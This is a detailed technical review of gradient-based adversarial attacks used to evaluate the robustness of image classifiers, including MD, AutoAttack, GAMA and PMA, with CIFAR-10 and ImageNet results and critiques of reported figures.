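| Bilateral | 9.27% | 28.90% | 39.05% | 100% | 9.23% | 36.00% |
| Sense | 8.49% | 27.29% | 40.14% | 100% | 9.90% | 37.90% |

PGD did better than a single-step attack, and with an unlimited budget it fooled the networks on every image. By contrast, *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a classifier of ballot marks that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with an unlimited budget. Ma and colleagues also tried 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and none of the points fooled the networks.

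The remaining sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, and the tests for it were less demanding. The transferred attacks came from undefended networks and had almost no effect, as a comparison with the first column shows. They were unlikely to reveal a weakness in any adversarially trained network.

SPSA, the other black-box attack, estimates gradients, and Uesato and colleagues used it to expose masked gradients. It works when the network's computed gradients are wrong or missing. When gradients are imbalanced, the computed gradient is correct but leads the attack in the wrong direction, and so does a good estimate of it.

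Square Attack doesn't follow a slope, which makes it a better test. Croce and Hein had already run it on three of the same defences and on two other Bilateral networks:

| Accuracy left | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, 1 run | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, 5 runs | Square Attack | PGD, cross-entropy, steps of $2\epsilon$, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scattering | 64.42% | 62.03% | 59.12% | 57.31% |
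| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.40% | 69.36% | 66.88% | 62.52% |
| Bilateral, second network | 69.62% | 67.77% | 66.77% | 61.03% |
| Bilateral, first network | 59.09% | 57.19% | 64.22% | 54.96% |
| Sense | 56.64% | 54.80% | 61.30% | 51.29% |

On the first three networks, Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, even when Auto-PGD had five runs. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is a known warning sign, so the claim that the usual tests cannot detect the problem is too strong. With steps of $2\epsilon$, however, PGD beat Square Attack on all five networks. An evaluator who had tuned the step size well would therefore have seen no warning from this comparison, even though the measured accuracy was still more than 20 points too high on the first three networks.

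Ma and colleagues' own data contain a similar result. SPSA, a black-box attack, fooled Adversarial Interpolation on 40.30% of images, Feature Scattering on 45.60% and Sense on 48.80% when run with MD's two-stage loss, beating white-box PGD by 9 to 14 points each time. This isn't a clean test for masking, because the two attacks used different losses, and an evaluator would have thought to run it only if they already suspected the loss. For Sense, no other black-box attack in these comparisons beat the white-box one. Square Attack did worse than Auto-PGD there, yet Auto-PGD with cross-entropy still left accuracy 22 points higher than AutoAttack did.

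## 2020–2023: Splitting the margin loss, then adding targets and other attacks

Dropping $-z_y$ helps when that term misdirects the search, but an evaluator testing a new network doesn't know which term to drop, and on a network with standard adversarial training, dropping either one weakens the attack. MD therefore tries the terms separately and then returns to the full margin. Ma and colleagues also built a multi-targeted version, MD-MT, and an ensemble, MDE. The results below come from the final version of their paper (2023), which covers 20 networks for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

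### One term first, then the full margin

One run of MD takes 100 steps of PGD:

1. Start at a random point inside the budget.
2. For the first 20 steps, increase only one term of the margin loss, either $z_{\max}$ or $-z_y$.
3. For the other 80 steps, increase the full margin, $z_{\max} - z_y$.
4. Return the point with the highest loss from the whole run, which need not be the last one.

The next run starts from a new random point and uses the other term in step 2, so an attacker needs at least two runs to try both terms.

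The step size follows a cosine curve in each stage. As Ma and colleagues write out the algorithm, step $k$ has size

$$\alpha_k = \epsilon\left(1 + \cos\frac{(k-1)\pi}{20}\right) \text{ for } k < 20, \qquad \alpha_k = \epsilon\left(1 + \cos\frac{(k-20)\pi}{80}\right) \text{ for } k \ge 20$$

With a budget of $8/255$, the first step is 16 levels on the 0–255 colour scale. By step 19, the step size has fallen to 0.4 levels. At step 20, the loss changes and the step size jumps back to 16 levels, then falls to zero at step 100. Auto-PGD also starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, but it shortens them only when progress stalls, whereas MD's schedule is the same for every image.

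A step of $2\epsilon$ moves a pixel to one end of its allowed range wherever it started, so the first step of the second stage discards the position that the first stage reached. The first stage affects the result only through the margin gradient at that position, whose direction decides which end each pixel moves to. Ma and colleagues describe the first stage as a form of initialization. It resembles the varied starting points of Tashiro and colleagues, except that MD takes 20 steps on one term of the loss instead of two steps on randomly weighted logits.

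The earlier example with one wrong class shows why MD needs both kinds of run. The input starts at $x = 0$, may move by up to 2 either way, and must reach $-2$. A run that begins with $z_2$ goes left from any starting point, because $z_2$ rises by 1 per unit in that direction. At $-2$ the margin also rises towards the left, so the second stage stays there and the attack succeeds. A run that begins with $-z_1$ goes right from any point above $-0.5$, ends at $+2$, and stays there in the second stage, so five eighths of these runs fail. On a network where $z_{\max}$ was the misleading term, the roles would be reversed.

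The same idea could apply to other losses. For a loss with more than two terms, Ma and colleagues suggested but did not test two options: sorting the terms into two groups whose gradients conflict, or picking the two terms that conflict most.

### Adding targets and other attacks

MD-MT replaces $z_{\max}$ with the logit of one chosen wrong class, $z_t$. Its first stage increases $z_t$ or $-z_y$, and its second stage increases $z_t - z_y$, the loss that MultiTargeted uses throughout. The attack targets each wrong class in turn and keeps the strongest result. On CIFAR-10, running 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes takes 900 steps per image.

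MDE replaces two of AutoAttack's four attacks, targeted DLR with MD-MT and Square Attack with MD. It keeps FAB and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Ma and colleagues kept the cross-entropy attack because they found that the ensemble did better when it included one. They dropped Square Attack because they were interested in white-box robustness and problems with gradients.

That second exchange leaves MDE with only gradient-based attacks, so all four could fail together on a network whose gradients are useless. On Xiao and colleagues' network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, Square Attack lowered accuracy 12 points further than targeted DLR did, and no attack in MDE would make up that difference. An evaluator who runs MDE also loses RobustBench's warning, which depends on Square Attack succeeding after the gradient attacks have finished. All 24 networks tested had some form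 of adversarial training, so the tests could not measure how much the lack of a gradient-free attack matters.

### Where the gains come from

The table covers the four defences with the clearest signs of imbalance, plus TRADES for contrast. Each entry is the CIFAR-10 accuracy after the attack, with a perturbation budget of $8/255$.

| | Bilateral | Sense | Feature Scattering | Adversarial Interpolation | TRADES |
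|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.73% | 91.51% | 89.98% | 90.25% | 84.92% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 61.20% | 60.61% | 69.35% | 73.05% | 54.98% |
| MD | 39.39% | 39.91% | 42.16% | 45.07% | 52.74% |
| MD-MT | 37.03% | 34.87% | 36.72% | 37.54% | 52.51% |
| MDE | 36.48% | 33.84% | 36.25% | 36.55% | 52.51% |
| AutoAttack | 36.61% | 34.19% | 36.65% | 36.46% | 52.54% |

On the four misleading defences, switching from PGD to MD lowered accuracy by 21 to 28 points. Adding targets lowered it by another 2 to 8 points, and adding the other attacks lowered it by about 1 point or less. MDE's largest advantage over AutoAttack was 0.40 points. On TRADES, accuracy was 2.5 points lower under MDE than under PGD, and almost all of that drop came from switching from PGD to MD.

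The corrections change the ranking of the defences. Under PGD, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scattering are the two most robust of the 20 networks, Bilateral is sixth and Sense is eighth. Under MDE, these four rank 16th to 19th. TRADES moves from twelfth to sixth, although its accuracy barely changes.

MD differs from the PGD baseline in at least three ways: it uses the margin instead of cross-entropy, it splits the margin, and it takes much larger steps than the baseline's $\epsilon/10$. Croce and Hein also ran PGD on Adversarial Interpolation, Feature Scattering and Sense, but with steps of $2\epsilon$. Their attack and the baseline both used cross-entropy, 100 steps and five runs, so comparing them roughly isolates the effect of step size. Larger steps alone lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points, about two fifths of MD's total improvement over the baseline. The remaining 11 to 17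 points must come from the change of loss, MD's shrinking steps and possibly a different number of runs, since Ma and colleagues do not report how many runs MD had.

Switching from cross-entropy to the plain margin probably explains little of that remainder, at least on Adversarial Interpolation, where Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD with the margin loss still left about 64% accuracy. Ma and colleagues included their own margin baseline, a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Its results are hard to trust because it left an undefended network with 37.73% accuracy, while PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

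**Targets without a better loss.** Ma and colleagues also ran three older targeted attacks, and their results on the misleading defences are far apart:

| Accuracy left | Bilateral | Sense | Feature Scattering | Adversarial Interpolation | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTargeted | 57.51% | 48.40% | 43.37% | 66.30% | 52.61% |
| Targeted FAB | 38.36% | 35.50% | 38.54% | 39.10% | 53.06% |
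| Targeted DLR | 38.55% | 35.94% | 37.29% | 37.53% | 52.53% |
| MD-MT | 37.03% | 34.87% | 36.72% | 37.54% | 52.51% |

On TRADES, MultiTargeted came within 0.1 points of the best attack. It also did well on Feature Scattering, where it lowered accuracy by 26 points more than PGD. But it was 20 points behind MD-MT on Bilateral and almost 29 points behind on Adversarial Interpolation. Fixing the target removes the competition among wrong classes but does not reduce the $-z_y$ term, which can still misdirect every run when it dominates the loss.

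Targeted DLR also contains $z_y$, yet it matched MD-MT on Adversarial Interpolation. As with untargeted DLR, this may be because the true class has almost no weight in the gradient when the wrong logits are nearly tied, whereas MultiTargeted's loss always gives the target and the true class equal weight. If the target's logit is below the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits, the true class's term in targeted DLR changes sign and the attack slightly *raises* $z_y$, the direction that worked in Ma and colleagues' plot for this network.

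Nobody has tested this explanation, and step size could also explain the result. Ma and colleagues ran MultiTargeted with fixed steps of $\epsilon/10$, the same as for PGD, whereas Gowal and colleagues had used the Adam optimizer with steps that started large and shrank. The 66.30% thus shows that targets are not enough when the steps are small, but it may understate the strength of MultiTargeted as its designers ran it.

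Adding targets to DLR lowered accuracy on the four defences by a further 8 to 15 points, compared with 2 to 8 for MD. Ma and colleagues conclude that trying different targets avoids some of the imbalance. If so, using targets and splitting the loss partly correct the same error, which would explain why their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Some of the gain from targets may also come from more searching. Nobody compared MD-MT with nine runs of MD, which would have tested this.

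### Which parts of MD matter

Ma and colleagues took MD apart on one network, Adversarial Interpolation. They report success rates, which convert to the following accuracies:

| Accuracy left on Adversarial Interpolation | MD | MD-MT |
|---|---|---|
| One term first, then the full margin | 45.07% | 37.54% |
| First stage only | 45.72% | 37.69% |
| Full margin first, then one term | 47.08% | 38.78% |

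The second stage improved MD by only 0.65 points and MD-MT by 0.15 points, although it takes four fifths of the steps. Reversing the order of the stages weakened the attack more than leaving out the full margin did, probably because the attack then ends on a loss that doesn't measure success, since a high $z_{\max}$ doesn't fool the classifier if $z_y$ is higher still.

These results support the diagnosis of imbalance for this network, but they generalize poorly to networks without it. Ma and colleagues ran MD with a single loss throughout on a network with standard adversarial training. The network kept 61.10% accuracy when MD used only $z_{\max}$, 55.07% when it used only $-z_y$, and 46.31% under the complete attack. MD therefore needs its second stage to be useful as a general test.

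In the same experiment, using the full margin for the whole run left that network with 48.47% accuracy, and splitting the loss lowered this by another 2.2 points. On a network trained the same way but with label smoothing, splitting lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. If splitting worked only by correcting imbalance, it should have helped more on the smoothed network. Part of MD's advantage may come from variety, because each kind of first stage sends the search to a different region of the allowed perturbations.

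The ablation also suggests that the code for MD-MT differs from the published algorithm. As printed, the algorithm alternates between $-z_y$ and $z_t$ on successive passes through the list of classes, beginning with $-z_y$. But 900 steps are enough for only one pass, so the attack would never increase $z_t$ alone. Its first stage would be the same for every target, and MD-MT without a second stage would amount to nine restarts on $-z_y$, the term that misleads attacks on this network. Such an attack could hardly have reduced accuracy to 37.69%. The code probably counts passes differently and begins with $z_t$.

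Ma and colleagues varied the first stage from 5 to 50 steps while keeping the total at 100. The attack was weaker near both ends of that range. A first stage of 20 steps worked best on Sense, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, and 25 steps worked best on Bilateral.

They also varied the first stage's initial step size from $2/255$ to $20/255$, and larger steps gave clearly stronger attacks. They recommend a value between $2\epsilon$ and $3\epsilon$, though the largest they tested was $2.5\epsilon$. After projection, a first step of $3\epsilon$ has the same effect as one of $2\epsilon$, but the larger value changes how many later steps are still long enough to cross the whole range.

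Both experiments used the four networks on which MD gains most over PGD. The default settings therefore suit those networks particularly well, and in the main comparison MD gets some benefit from tuning that the baselines did not have. This tuning could explain some of the small gains, but the gains of 20 points or more are much too large to be explained this way.

### How MD compares with the best earlier attacks

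PGD with small steps is a weak baseline. MD's lead shrinks to 4.11 points on Bilateral, 2.33 on Sense and 1.62 on Feature Scattering when it is compared with the best of five untargeted attacks. On Adversarial Interpolation, FAB was more effective than MD, reducing accuracy to 43.96% compared with 45.07% for MD.

Ma and colleagues added FAB to the comparison late. In an intermediate version of the paper, which covered 17 networks without FAB, they reported that MD led by 6.41 points on Sense and 5.78 on Adversarial Interpolation. They counted six networks on which MD beat every other untargeted attack by more than 2 points. With FAB included, MD does so on only three CIFAR-10 networks. Three of the 11 networks that the final paper counts as affected are ImageNet networks, on which FAB was too slow to run. Adding FAB had reduced MD's lead by more than a point on several ordinary CIFAR-10 networks,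 so it might also have eliminated the ImageNet leads of 1.1 to 1.5 points.

Ma and colleagues attribute FAB's success to its ability to leave the budget. They tracked the imbalance ratio on five images from Adversarial Interpolation. The ratio fell during FAB's first steps, which went outside the budget, and tended to rise again between steps 10 and 16 as FAB reduced the size of the change. It fluctuated widely under Tashiro and colleagues' attack after the two initial steps, and stayed low under MD. They cite FAB's behaviour as the reason for MD's large first steps, but unlike FAB, MD projects every step back into the budget and never computes a gradient outside it.

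Among the targeted attacks, Ma and colleagues call MD-MT the strongest on average, which is correct. It left the lowest accuracy on 13 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, and targeted DLR did so on the other seven. But on 16 of the 20, MD-MT was within 0.06 points of the best older attack, or six images out of 10,000. It had a larger lead on only four:

| Network | Best older targeted attack | MD-MT | Lead |
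|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 38.36% | 37.03% | 1.33 points |
| Sense | 35.50% | 34.87% | 0.63 points |
| Feature Scattering | 37.29% | 36.72% | 0.57 points |
| MMA | 41.72% | 41.45% | 0.27 points |

The paper's results show that differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point are within the noise. On a network trained with hypersphere embedding, which constrains the network's features, MD-MT alone left 51.04% accuracy, while MDE, which includes MD-MT, left 51.06%. An ensemble cannot be weaker than one of its members if both use the same runs, so these figures must come from separate runs with different random starts. Similarly, AutoAttack left 54.91% accuracy on a network where one of its members, targeted DLR, left 54.88%.

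The comparison between the ensembles needs the same caution. Ma and colleagues state that MDE does better than AutoAttack on 16 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. Their table gives it 15 wins, two ties and three losses. The sixteenth win appears to be Adversarial Interpolation, for which the table prints a change of −0.09 points although MDE left 36.55% and AutoAttack 36.46%. The sign is wrong, and MDE did slightly worse. Of the 15 real wins, 11 were by 0.05 points or less. The other four were on the same networks on which MD-MT had its clear leads:

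| Network | AutoAttack | MDE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scattering | 36.65% | 36.25% | 0.40 points |
| Sense | 34.19% | 33.84% | 0.35 points |
| MMA | 41.51% | 41.34% | 0.17 points |
| Bilateral | 36.61% | 36.48% | 0.13 points |

MD-MT beat targeted DLR by 1.52 points on Bilateral, but the gap shrank to 0.13 points when each attack was part of an ensemble. This is probably because both ensembles include FAB, whose targeted version was already slightly stronger than targeted DLR on this network.

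The table of untargeted results has another error in the row for Dynamic, a method that trains on gradually stronger attacks. Nearly all the entries are copied from the row for MMA. As printed, MD left 44.94% accuracy and another attack left only 44.30%, yet the last column gives MD a lead of 0.48 points. The intermediate version seems to have swapped the two methods' names, and the row that fits Dynamic's ordinary accuracy gives 43.82% for MD, which yields exactly the printed lead. With this correction, MD was the strongest untargeted attack on 19 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. This is a strong result for a single untargeted attack, and more useful than MDE's small margin over AutoAttack.

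### MD and AutoAttack on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues also claim that MD, a single untargeted attack, can beat AutoAttack on ImageNet. Their main example is XCiT-S, a vision transformer, which is a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Its accuracy was 40.26% under MD, compared with 41.78% under AutoAttack on the RobustBench leaderboard.

However, Ma and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on ImageNet. They compared their results with published ones, which is safe only if both tests used the same images. This can be checked using the ordinary accuracies in the package that Croce and colleagues distribute with RobustBench. In the table, ODI is the attack that uses Tashiro and colleagues' varied starting points.

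| Network | Ordinary accuracy, RobustBench | Ordinary accuracy, MD tests | AutoAttack, RobustBench | ODI, MD tests | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | 72.34% | 72.53% | 41.78% | 41.63% | 40.26% |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 64.02% | 63.87% | 34.96% | 36.41% | 35.31% |
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | 62.56% | 62.40% | 29.22% | 31.23% | 29.76% |
| ResNet-50, fast adversarial training | 55.62% | 53.82% | 26.24% | 26.31% | 25.34% |

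None of the ordinary accuracies match. The small fluctuations that Croce and colleagues warn different software versions can cause don't fully explain this. Their example command for ImageNet uses 5,000 images, so accuracy moves in steps of 0.02 points, and all their ImageNet figures fit this pattern. Ma and colleagues must have used a different number of images, because their 72.53% and 63.87% don't fit it.

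For the network with fast adversarial training, the difference in images or preparation explains the whole result. Its accuracy was 0.9 points lower under MD than under AutoAttack, but it was already 1.8 points lower in the MD test before any attack. In both tests, the network still classified about 47% of the images it had originally got right correctly after the attack. The other two ResNet-50 networks were more accurate under MD than under AutoAttack, by 0.35 and 0.54 points.

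On the remaining network, XCiT-S, MD left 1.52 points less accuracy than the published AutoAttack figure, even though ordinary accuracy was slightly higher in the MD tests. With 5,000 images, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a gap this large would be unusual but not extraordinary. Another reason for doubt is that ODI also beat the published AutoAttack figure on XCiT-S, after losing to AutoAttack by more than a point on every CIFAR-10 network. Either AutoAttack is unusually weak on this transformer, or the images in the MD tests were easier to attack. Running AutoAttack on the same images would show which.

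## 2020–2026: Searched ensembles and stronger single attacks

Running every attack on every target takes a lot of computation, especially on a robust network, where the attacks fail on many images and so run for the full number of steps. To reduce this computation, some researchers have let an algorithm choose which attacks to combine and how long to run each one. Others have strengthened single attacks so that one run finds most of the adversarial examples an ensemble would.

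### Running attacks in sequence

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) runs attacks one after another, starting each from the image that the previous one produced, whereas an ordinary ensemble runs them separately. A projection between attacks keeps the image within the overall budget. An early attack may bring the image close to a decision boundary, and a later attack with a different loss can then push it across.

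A policy is a list of attacks, each with its own number of steps $t_i$ and its own perturbation limit. The search looks for the policy that minimizes

$$-(\text{number of images fooled}) + \alpha \sum_i t_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the price of a step. The pool contains 32 attacks, but no single search used them all. Six are for $\ell_\infty$ budgets, six are for $\ell_2$ budgets, and 19 make changes that no norm limits, such as adding fog. The last one does nothing, which allows shorter sequences. Each $\ell_\infty$ attack has eight possible step counts and eight possible limits, so there are $(7 \times 8 \times 8)^3$, or about 90 million, sequences of length three. A genetic algorithm explored them by recombining and mutating the better policies. It took three GPU-days, using 4,000 training images from CIFAR-10.

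The best $\ell_\infty$ policy was simple:

1. MultiTargeted with 50 steps per target.
2. MultiTargeted again, with 25 steps per target.
3. A margin attack with 125 steps.

With nine targets, this takes $450 + 225 + 125 = 800$ gradient computations, 84% of them for MultiTargeted. All three attacks use the full budget of $8/255$, so being able to vary the limit made no difference here.

| Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 | Gradient computations | Adversarial training | TRADES | MMA |
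|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTargeted alone | 900 | 50.12% | 52.01% | 41.85% |
| Best ensemble of separate attacks | 800 | 49.58% | 51.51% | 41.56% |
| Searched sequence | 800 | 49.18% | 51.19% | 40.87% |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25% | 51.28% | 41.44% |

The middle two rows are the most informative because they compare running attacks in sequence with running them separately, using the same nominal amount of computation. On the seven CIFAR-10 networks tested, the sequence reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points more than the separate runs. It also beat AutoAttack on all seven, by 0.07 to 0.68 points.

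The claimed sixfold reduction in computation compared with AutoAttack is less certain. Mao and colleagues count 4,850 gradient computations for AutoAttack, far more than the 1,900 in its standard settings. They also say they combine the results of all "sub-policies", the shorter sequences left by skipping attacks. If they ran each of these, they would need at least 1,400 gradient computations, even if they reused intermediate results.

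The search doesn't need to be repeated for every defence. The policy above came from a search on one adversarially trained network, and a new search on each target network lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 percentage points on average.

### Building an ensemble greedily

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, went back to separate attacks and replaced the genetic search with a simpler rule. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty ensemble $A$. If $Q(A)$ is the share of images that the ensemble fools, each round adds the attack $a$ and step count $t$ with the highest value of

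$$\frac{Q(A \cup \{(a,t)\}) - Q(A)}{t}$$

Suppose one candidate would fool 20 more images in 100 steps and another would fool 10 more in 25 steps. The second fools more images per step (0.4 compared with 0.2), so the procedure adds it first. The procedure stops when no candidate would fool any additional images or when the total would exceed 1,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues prove that this greedy rule builds an ensemble that reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same attacks and total steps. The proof uses the fact that an attack never adds more successes to a large ensemble than to a smaller part of it, since the larger ensemble may already fool some of the same images. The guarantee is loose, because if the best ensemble could fool half the images, AutoAE might fool only 32%. It also covers only the network and images used for the construction,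 not a new defence.

The $\ell_\infty$ pool had five attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, FAB, a margin attack and MultiTargeted. Liu and colleagues built the ensemble on an older network, ranked 49th on its leaderboard, to see whether it would transfer to stronger ones. After seven rounds, they removed any attack that was also present with more steps, which left four. Removing the shorter runs could lose a few successes, because a short run of Auto-PGD isn't the same as the first part of a long one. Building the ensemble took about half the GPU time of Mao and colleagues' search.

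They then tested 45 leading defences from RobustBench, with $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ budgets. AutoAE matched or beat both AutoAttack and the searched sequences on all but one, but the margins were tiny. On the first ten CIFAR-10 networks for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, accuracy was 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, or one to nine images out of 10,000. AutoAE's main advantage is reaching this level with fewer steps and little expert work.

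A gradient-free attack is a poor use of steps on a network with useful gradients, so a search run on such a network will tend to leave it out. Mao and colleagues' search could have selected one but didn't, and AutoAE's $\ell_\infty$ pool had none. Like MDE, neither ensemble would have a substitute for Square Attack on a network with useless gradients.

### Guiding a single run

MultiTargeted explores several classes by giving each its own run. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), tried to get a similar effect within one run. Their attack, GAMA, maximizes

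$$\max_{i \ne y} p_i(\tilde{x}) - p_y(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \,\lVert p(\tilde{x}) - p(x) \rVert_2^2$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked one and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. The first two terms are a margin between probabilities instead of logits. The last is a relaxation term, which rewards any change in the probabilities. Its weight $\lambda$ falls steadily to zero during the run, so the attack finishes on the margin alone.

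In the gradient, the relaxation term gives each class a weight proportional to how far its probability has already moved. Suppose that the true class and two wrong classes start at 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and after a few steps they stand at 0.55, 0.24 and 0.21. The margin would still push towards the first wrong class. With $\lambda = 25$, the combined gradient is

$$-3.5\,\nabla p_1 + 0.5\,\nabla p_2 + 3\,\nabla p_3$$

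so the attack now pushes mainly towards the third class, which has been easier to raise. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this to momentum, because earlier progress affects the next step.

GAMA-MT is the multi-targeted form, which aims the margin at each of the five leading wrong classes in turn. The tests on CIFAR-10 allow a comparison at equal computation, with 100 steps per run:

| Accuracy left | GAMA, 1 run | GAMA, 5 runs | MultiTargeted, 5 targets | GAMA-MT, 5 targets |
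|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.04% | 49.81% | 49.76% | 49.41% |
| TRADES | 53.29% | 53.17% | 53.32% | 53.09% |
| MART, small network | 48.12% | 47.92% | 47.76% | 47.58% |
| Training with extra unlabelled data | 59.81% | 59.65% | 59.86% | 59.56% |

Five runs of GAMA did better than MultiTargeted on four of the ten networks tested, worse on five and the same on one. Guidance and targets are therefore about equally useful for 500 steps. But a single GAMA run used a fifth of the computation and was never more than 0.4 points behind MultiTargeted. FAB, the next-best untargeted attack, took about six times as long as GAMA for the same number of steps.

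GAMA-MT combines the two ideas. It left the lowest accuracy on all ten networks, 0.08 to 0.40 points below five untargeted runs of GAMA, and its advantage was larger on ImageNet. Because GAMA-MT targets only five leading classes, it could miss an easier target further down the list, though Melamed and colleagues' results with MALT suggest that this is rare.

### Changing the loss partway through

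A run can also switch between existing losses. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* divides 100 steps of PGD into equal stages and uses a different loss in each. Each stage starts where the previous one ended, so the attack takes the same computation as with a single loss.

The paper tested this on 25 adversarially trained networks. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more on CIFAR-10, and 2.08 more on ImageNet, than using the better of the two losses alone. Switching from the margin loss to DLR made almost no difference. Switching therefore seems to help only when the losses are different enough to lead the search to new parts of the input space.

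The average gains come from tests with small fixed steps of $\epsilon/4$, which weaken any attack. The advantage was smaller against stronger attacks that used the same decaying step sizes. The alternating attack, which uses cross-entropy, margin and DLR in sequence, beat GAMA on 11 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks and MD on 13, usually by less than 0.3 points. MD can try only one term of the margin in a single run, but the alternating attack still beat it on 12 networks when each had five runs.

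The defence that RobustBench lists as Zhang2020Geometry stood out. GAMA reduced its accuracy to 60.72% and the alternating attack reduced it to 59.62%. Cross-entropy alone reduced it only to 66.67%, so the choice of loss also mattered most on this network.

### A margin between probabilities

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) combines several of these ideas. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, took MD's two-stage attack and replaced the logits in its loss with probabilities:

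$$L_{\text{PM}} = p_{\max} - p_y$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class probability. GAMA had used the same margin four years earlier, and Sriramanan and colleagues had already found it stronger than the logit version on a TRADES network. Xie and colleagues analyse why it might work and test it much more widely.

Its gradient is a weighted sum of two familiar ones:

$$\nabla L_{\text{PM}} = p_y \,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla \log p_{\max}$$

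The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, which lowers the true class's probability, and the second is targeted cross-entropy, which raises the runner-up's. The logit margin is the same sum with both weights fixed at 1, because $z_{\max} - z_y = \log p_{\max} - \log p_y$. The probability margin's weights change during the attack.

The table uses a network with four classes as an example. It gives the weight of each wrong logit's gradient relative to that of the true class, first for probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and then for 0.42, 0.38, 0.10 and 0.10.

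| Loss | Runner-up, early | Each other wrong class, early | Runner-up, late | Each other wrong class, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Probability margin | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Early in the attack, the probability margin loss raises the logits of several wrong classes, as cross-entropy does. As the runner-up's probability approaches that of the true class, the attack concentrates on the runner-up. This may help where an attack using the logit margin focuses on one class too soon.

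It doesn't solve every problem of that kind. In the one-dimensional example used earlier to explain MultiTargeted, the probability margin is lowest at $\delta = 0$, like the logit margin, so half of all starts still climb the wrong side and it does worse than cross-entropy.

PMA's first stage, which like MD's uses only one term of the loss, may supply the missing help. Xie and colleagues use a single run, and their algorithm as printed starts it with $-p_y$. The gradient of $-p_y$ is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y$, a positive factor that doesn't change PGD's sign step. In that form, PMA is equivalent to 25 steps on cross-entropy followed by 75 on the probability margin, so it is also an alternating attack.

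Using probabilities also brings back a weakness of cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes on very confident networks. PMA probably avoids this problem in Xie and colleagues' tests because adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, but it would be risky as the only attack on an unfamiliar defence.

### PMA against MD and AutoAttack

Xie and colleagues tested 29 of the highest-ranked networks on RobustBench: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet. They first changed only the loss in ordinary PGD. The probability margin was the strongest loss on every network, and on ImageNet it beat the next-best loss by an average of 1.22 points. The benefit may have been larger there because having more classes gives an attack more ways to pursue the wrong one.

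The complete attack had a smaller lead over MD. The second-to-last column is for PMA+, which adds AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD with nine targets.

| Accuracy left | MD, 100 steps | PMA, 100 steps | PMA+, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RWRN-70-16 | 71.14% | 71.10% | 71.05% | 71.10% |
| CIFAR-10, Mixing | 68.59% | 68.43% | 67.91% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.86% | 42.83% | 42.63% | 42.68% |
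| ImageNet, Swin-L | 57.42% | 57.35% | 57.20% | 57.26% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 56.49% | 55.94% | 55.81% | 55.86% |

PMA beat MD on all 29 networks, by 0.01 to 0.55 points, with the same number of steps. It also beat PGD with alternating losses by 0.05 to 0.64 points, although part of that difference may come from PMA's decaying step sizes. Splitting the 100 steps into two or five shorter runs made PMA weaker.

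With 100 steps, PMA did better than AutoAttack on two networks, tied on one and was at most 0.37 points behind on the rest. The paper's text reports three wins, but its table shows two and a tie. On one ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328, about 31 times as long.

PMA+ reduced accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, and took about a quarter of the time. Both contain targeted Auto-PGD, so on these networks one 100-step run of PMA added more than AutoAttack's other three attacks combined. A difference of 0.15 points is only 15 images on CIFAR-10, so the shorter running time matters more than the further drop in accuracy.

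Xie and colleagues also kept adding attacks until they had 17. On nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, the full set left accuracy only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than AutoAttack did. The exception was Mixing, a defence that combines classifiers to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Its accuracy was 67.07% under all 17 attacks, 68.06% under AutoAttack and 68.43% under PMA. Xie and colleagues report a difference of under a point between one attack and 17, but that is the difference between AutoAttack and the full set, and the difference between PMA alone and the full set is 1.36 points.

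Mixing is also the CIFAR-10 network on which PGD's results differed most between losses, with 74.96% accuracy remaining under cross-entropy and 69.49% under the probability margin. A large gap between the results of low-compute attacks may be a useful sign that evaluating a network requires a larger ensemble.

### A million images

PMA's speed made a much larger test possible. Xie and colleagues built a dataset called CC1M by selecting a million images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. They removed missing images and icons, then kept the images whose features were most typical according to a statistical measure of outliers.

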